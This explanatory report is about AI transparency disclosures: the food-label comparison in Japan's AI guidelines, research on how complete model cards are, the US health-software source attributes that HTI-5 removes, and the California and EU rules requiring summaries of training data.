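### Japan's guidelines and the food comparison

Model cards, which researchers at Google proposed in 2019, are also supposed to cover performance. A Japanese government document later repeated a comparison between model cards and food labels, but the comparison has little official authority.

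Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published version 1.0 of its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* in July 2021. The guidelines are not legally binding. They set "action targets" for companies and illustrate them with hypothetical examples, which companies are free to ignore. Under Action Target 3-3-1, companies that develop AI, operate it or supply data for it should understand how such companies share information with one another.

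In the first example under this target, an imaginary company looks into existing efforts to standardise that information. One is a proposal for model cards, based on the belief that AI models should have labels about their performance, just as ingredient labels on food help consumers make responsible choices. The comparison is limited to that sentence, which has a footnote citing Google's model card website. METI did not examine whether the comparison holds, and the sentence is about ingredient lists, not the Nutrition Facts panel. The company then says that no standard procedure exists for documenting the performance and quality of models, and that it will draw on existing efforts when setting up its own system.

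The next example has a warning that applies to any label for the public. Users should have enough information about an AI system, but many of them know little about AI, so it is not appropriate to give them huge amounts of detail or information that only experts can understand. The example suggests a fuller list for the businesses that operate a system: the source, amount and distribution of the data, the choice of algorithm, the test conditions and the accuracy achieved. Twilio's label for Console Assistant has no line for test conditions or accuracy.

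Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued version 1.1 of its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* in January 2022. In April 2024 the government combined these guidelines with two older sets from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The current version, the two ministries' *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), is also non-binding.

The food comparison remained after the merger, both in the appendix that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in English in 2025 and in the Japanese appendix to the ministry's March 2026 version. It is still one sentence in an imaginary company's example, but the footnote now cites the page for Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running AI models. The warning about detail that only experts can understand also remains, as does the remark, which METI first published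 almost five years earlier, that no standard procedure exists for documenting models.

Japan's Cabinet Office has drafted a voluntary code on generative AI and intellectual property that covers training data. The December 2025 draft took a "comply or explain" approach, in which a company either publishes the information the code asks for, including a summary of its training data, or says why it has not. A company could therefore follow such a code while disclosing very little, whereas American food manufacturers must list the amount of sodium on their nutrition labels.

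### What published model cards contain

Model cards have spread mainly through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten cards with the documentation that AI ethics guidelines call for. They drew up a list of 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation templates, three earlier studies and the ten cards, then recorded whether each source covered each requirement.

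Five of the cards were drawn at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and the other five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The sample is small, but its bias should be towards better cards, since typical cards are unlikely to be better than the ones researchers had praised.

| Content | Cards that have it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the data, training process and results | 10 |
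| Links to further documentation | 10 |
| Details of the model's architecture and algorithms | 7 |
| How to use the model correctly, often with example code | 7 |
| Some assessment of risks | 6 |
| Results of an audit | 1 |
| How the model's outputs can be explained | 0 |
| Trade-offs between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness | 0 |
| Certification against a law or standard | 0 |

Almost all the cards also included the model's intended uses, but fewer covered its limits or the uses to avoid. Several included a warning that the model might be biased, but no details of how the developers had looked for bias or reduced it. None gave a full account of where, how and when the developers had obtained and processed the training data. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see the card as a marketing tool, which would explain why the cards are strongest where they make a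 model look capable.

Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements and the five trending cards covered 11. Some of the shortfall comes from the template, since a developer could complete every section of Google's original proposal and still cover only 20 of the requirements. The list is also demanding, and some items, such as how a system logs its users' activity, matter less for a model that people download and run themselves.

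Larger studies find similar gaps. *ES-Trace* (2026) notes that Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards and found that the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were among the least complete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories of what goes into models on Hugging Face and found the largest gaps in the fields drawn from model cards. Only 19 inventories had an entry for energy consumption.

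The studies disagree about how well cards report test results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 percent of 100 cards, while Liang and colleagues found evaluation to be one of the weakest sections. The most likely reason is that the studies chose different models. Hugging Face hosts many obscure models with almost no documentation, and these make up a larger share of a sample of 32,111 than of a selection of 100. *Atlas* also found that only about 20 percent of cards covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand why a model produces a given output.

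Even popular models don't always come with information about risks. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards and found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. The median length of those 18 cards was about 1,040 words, roughly twice that of popular cards overall, so the share of all popular models with such material may well be lower.

These studies mostly measure whether a card covers a topic, which is easier to check than whether the content is true. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what others got when they used the models. This is a more serious problem than a blank section because readers can't detect it from the card alone.

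Developers have a commercial reason to write fuller cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. This suggests that people notice model cards, though it does not show that they chose better models as a result. The commercial incentive may also lead developers to favour content that attracts users over content that would put them off.

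## Disclosure required by law for health AI and training data

Developers who write model cards voluntarily can leave out whatever makes a model look bad, unless a law requires them to disclose it. The United States required something like a model card for predictive tools in hospital software, and California and the European Union (EU) now require companies to publish summaries of the data they use to train generative AI. The federal rule ends on 28 December 2026, less than two years after it took effect. The training data rules remain, but the summaries published so far are vague.

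### Source attributes in hospital software

Hospitals keep patient records in software that often includes predictive tools. These tools may flag patients who are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or estimate who is likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to HHS (2023), 78 percent of office-based physicians and more than 96 percent of hospitals use certified software.

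In a rule called HTI-1, ONC required certified software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about it, known as "source attributes", from January 2025. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and a blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), describe attributes such as these:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what it outputs, which patients it is for, and which uses are out of scope
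- what data its developer trained and tested it on, and whether it uses demographic data
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
- its known risks and limits
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

The rule applies to any tool whose algorithm learned from training data, whatever it looks like on screen. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* lists alerts, dashboards, patient lists and documentation forms as possible examples.

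The company that makes the health record software writes the attributes for the tools it supplies. It must also let hospitals and others enter attributes, but the fields for another vendor's tool may be left empty. Users see the attributes described in plain language, on the screen or through a link. Certification mainly tests what the software can do, so it may not catch a wrong figure in the attributes.

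The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, promotes a similar voluntary document, the Applied Model Card, as a "nutrition label" for health AI. The card gives basic information about an AI tool that a health system uses or is considering. According to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), 36 health systems use the card, including Kaiser Permanente. That count does not show whether the card led any of them to choose a different tool.

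### Why ONC is dropping the requirement

ONC proposed removing the source attributes in December 2025, as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. It published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December, so the requirement is still in force in early December. ONC scaled back much of its proposal, removing 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of 34, but kept its changes on AI. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes both the source attributes for predictive tools and the duty to manage the tools' risks.

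ONC mainly argued that nobody was reading the attributes. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2025), it wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, entered or changed one. It also had seen no evidence that the rule had led anyone to drop a deficient algorithm. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it estimated that hospitals would choose more accurate sepsis tools and save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that those benefits were not appearing.

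This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the attributes had been available for less than a year and ONC pointed to no attempt to measure their use. Such counts are possible, since ONC cited one to justify removing a different feature, which reconciles medication lists from different providers. Customers of Epic, a large maker of record software, had reconciled 66 million medications in this way. ONC's claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background for source attributes came from software developers, who bear the cost of supplying them.

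ONC's argument about unequal treatment was stronger. HTI-1 covers certified record software, but ONC has no power over the many other companies that sell similar AI tools to hospitals. ONC also argued that removing the source attributes would cut costs and encourage innovation. But its estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it is little help in working out what the source attributes cost. The developers' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several changes in the final rule but did not mention their removal.

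Most public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the attributes mainly serve the hospital teams that buy AI tools and oversee their safety, not the clinicians ONC had in mind. TechTarget reported that WEDI, a health IT industry group, also opposed changing the requirements.

The California Department of Justice had asked hospitals about this in an inquiry that began in 2022. Many said that they relied on vendors' assurances that the vendors' tools were ethical and unbiased, and that they had little insight into how the models worked. The department argued that if clinicians find model cards hard to use, ONC should improve the cards rather than abolish them.

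One of the department's examples is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it used a patient's costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients cost less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The source attributes would not have measured this bias, but they include the tool's output, and a buyer who read that the tool predicted costs might have asked whether costs were a fair measure of need.

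From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract with the vendor. Large hospital systems can probably insist on it, but small ones may struggle to get it. The FDA reviews some predictive tools as medical devices, but Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the tools inside record software fall outside that review.

### Summaries of training data

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, counts twelve categories of required information. They include the kinds of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted works, and whether any are synthetic (generated by software).

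The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" from providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The duty began in August 2025. The two laws differ most in their format and enforcement, which Shen and colleagues compare:

| | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Developer's choice | Template from the European Commission |
| Enforcer | None named; probably the state attorney general, under the Unfair Competition Law | European Commission, since August 2026 |
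| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover |
| Private lawsuits | Only for people who lost money because of the failure to disclose | No explicit right to sue |

The AI developer xAI challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that a summary would expose trade secrets that the Fifth Amendment protects and that the First Amendment bars the state from compelling such speech. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and Orr wrote in October that xAI was appealing.

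OpenAI's summary for California lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Anyone who follows AI could have guessed these categories, and a copyright holder cannot learn from them whether OpenAI used a particular work.

Companies have a good reason to be vague about their training data, because copyright holders are suing AI developers and a detailed summary could help the plaintiffs. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally risk a small penalty for an incomplete summary to avoid a much larger liability under copyright or privacy law. A $2,500 penalty does little to deter this.

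### The three gaps

Shen and colleagues sort the weaknesses of such laws into three gaps. The specification gap is the mismatch between a disclosure rule's purpose and what it requires companies to disclose. The table lists some possible purposes of a training data law and the minimum a developer would have to disclose to serve each.

| What someone wants to know | Minimum disclosure | Do AB 2013 or the EU summary rules require it? |
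|---|---|---|
| Whether the data include any personal information | A general description | Yes |
| Whether the data include a particular book | Answers to queries about specific works | No |
| Whether the data are representative of a population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
| Whether the people who labelled the data received fair pay | A description of the workers and their pay | No |

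Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its chatbot on one of her novels. In its summary, the company states that its data include books, some of them under copyright. That would be true whether or not the company used her novel.

The novelist could ask the chatbot to recite a chapter, but the result would not settle whether the novel was in the training data. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it on request, and researchers have found that models can also generate a passage word for word when it does not appear in their training data.

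The novelist needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access. The novelist would submit the text, and the developer would say whether it is in the training data. This works best with long, distinctive passages, since a short one may also appear in reviews or other books. No current law requires developers to answer such queries. Someone would also have to check the answers against the data, which developers usually keep secret. Even a truthful "yes" would not show that the developer had broken the law, because it is still disputed whether training on copyrighted work is fair use.

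The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose by law and what anyone checks and punishes. Shen and colleagues say a disclosure law should name a lead agency, give it enough resources, and set penalties in proportion to the violation, and that AB 2013 does none of these. The EU has a named enforcer and large fines, but it still has to find out whether a developer's summary is accurate. If a developer names a dataset, outsiders with access to that dataset can sometimes test whether the model was trained on it. Finding a dataset that the developer left out is much harder, because outsiders have to guess which datasets to test.

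An accurate summary may also have no effect, which is the impact gap. This is partly because data are an imperfect guide to a model's behaviour. A developer can compensate for having too few examples from one group by giving them more weight in training, and a model can be biased even if its data are representative. Someone who chose between two models based on their data summaries could easily pick the worse one.

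Orr doubts that more detailed lists of contents would produce much accountability, because they would not explain why a company chose its data. AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers, but do not disclose how the crawlers prioritise pages. Research on crawlers suggests that this prioritisation can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr adds that developers tend to write documentation after making their decisions and present a messy process as a tidy story, so readers can't see where the developers might have chosen differently.

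This criticism is fair for people who want to contest how companies build datasets, but it does not help the novelist, who needs to know whether a book is in the data. Reasons are also harder to verify than contents. An auditor with access to the data could confirm that a book is there, but would have to take the developer's word for why it was included.

### When readers and makers respond

These doubts are older than AI. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies and described how a successful one works. Readers use the information in a decision they have to make anyway, such as which product to buy. Makers notice that customers behave differently and improve the product to win them back. The policy fails if readers don't act or makers don't notice. Shen and colleagues cite the trio's finding that disclosure is often ineffective because the information is poor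 or companies find loopholes.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic, arguing that mandated disclosure usually fails because it produces more information than most people can understand or use. ONC makes a similar argument against source attributes. The California summaries fail for a more basic reason, since even a determined reader of OpenAI's summary would find almost nothing to act on.

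A disclosure can work without everyone reading it, because experts and journalists can read it for the public, and a hospital's purchasing team can read it for its clinicians. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, for instance, compares how much AI companies disclose. In December 2025, just before AB 2013 took effect, it found that training data were still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Expert readers are a good answer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider if a disclosure is detailed but difficult, but not if it is vague, because an expert can't extract facts that a company left out.

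Companies may also improve a product before anyone reads the disclosure, as food makers did when they had to declare trans fat. Shen and colleagues suggest that an AI company that had to disclose how it collected its data might be less willing to train on the output of a competitor's model if the competitor's terms forbid it. This is plausible, but there is no clear evidence yet that AB 2013 has led any developer to change its training data. Writing a vague disclosure is also much cheaper than getting new data, just as adding sesame was cheaper for bakeries than keeping it out.

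The EU template gives companies a standard format, so readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question and see which company avoided it. California's earlier privacy disclosures had no standard format, and critics called them "functionally useless". But a standard format does not ensure that the answers are true, and app developers have submitted many inaccurate privacy labels on Apple's standard form.

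### Signed, machine-readable labels

In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose an AI "nutrition label" that software can read. They argue that most existing labels are documents for people, with no standard data format or version number. Their label would be a structured file with fixed fields for a model's purpose, data sources, fairness, energy use, limits and category under laws such as the AI Act. For example, a hospital's software could then reject any tool whose label did not cover children.

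Their sample label is for a tool that helps decide which patients to treat first. One line gives a "disparate impact ratio" of 0.87. This measure compares how often two groups get a favourable result:

$$\text{disparate impact ratio} = \frac{\text{rate in the disadvantaged group}}{\text{rate in the advantaged group}}$$

If the tool gave priority to 50 percent of one group and 43.5 percent of the other, the ratio would be $43.5/50 = 0.87$. A ratio of 1 would mean the rates were equal.

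The developer would also sign the label cryptographically. Software computes a hash of the label, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the developer signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then confirm who signed the label and that nobody has changed it since.

Suppose the developer tested the tool only at hospitals where it does well and got a ratio of 0.87, when a representative group of hospitals would have given 0.60. The developer signs a label that says 0.87, and the signature is valid. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe it as the difference between integrity and truthfulness. Their main remedy is to have independent auditors repeat the developer's test on the same data, with a hash to prove that the data have not changed.

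Such an audit would catch a developer who had made up the figure, but not one who had picked favourable hospitals, because an auditor with the same data would also get 0.87. To catch that, the auditor would need to choose new test data or watch the tool in use. Wasi and colleagues suggest spot checks on live systems, and would revoke a label's certificate if the tool's performance drifted from the certified figures. These checks would provide most of the assurance, but they require money and access, which a file format doesn't provide.

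The labels might also be harder to compare than they look. Developers would have to report at least two fairness measures, but could choose which ones if they explained why. Two tools for the same job could therefore have complete, signed labels with no fairness measure in common.

If something went wrong, the signature would keep a vendor from quietly revising a figure or denying having published it. Wasi and colleagues expect such labels to spread through purchasing rules, as did software bills of materials, which are inventories of a program's components that became a common requirement in US government contracts. Hospitals that lose the federal source attributes on 28 December could likewise require a signed label in their contracts, along with the right to test the tool on their own patients' data.
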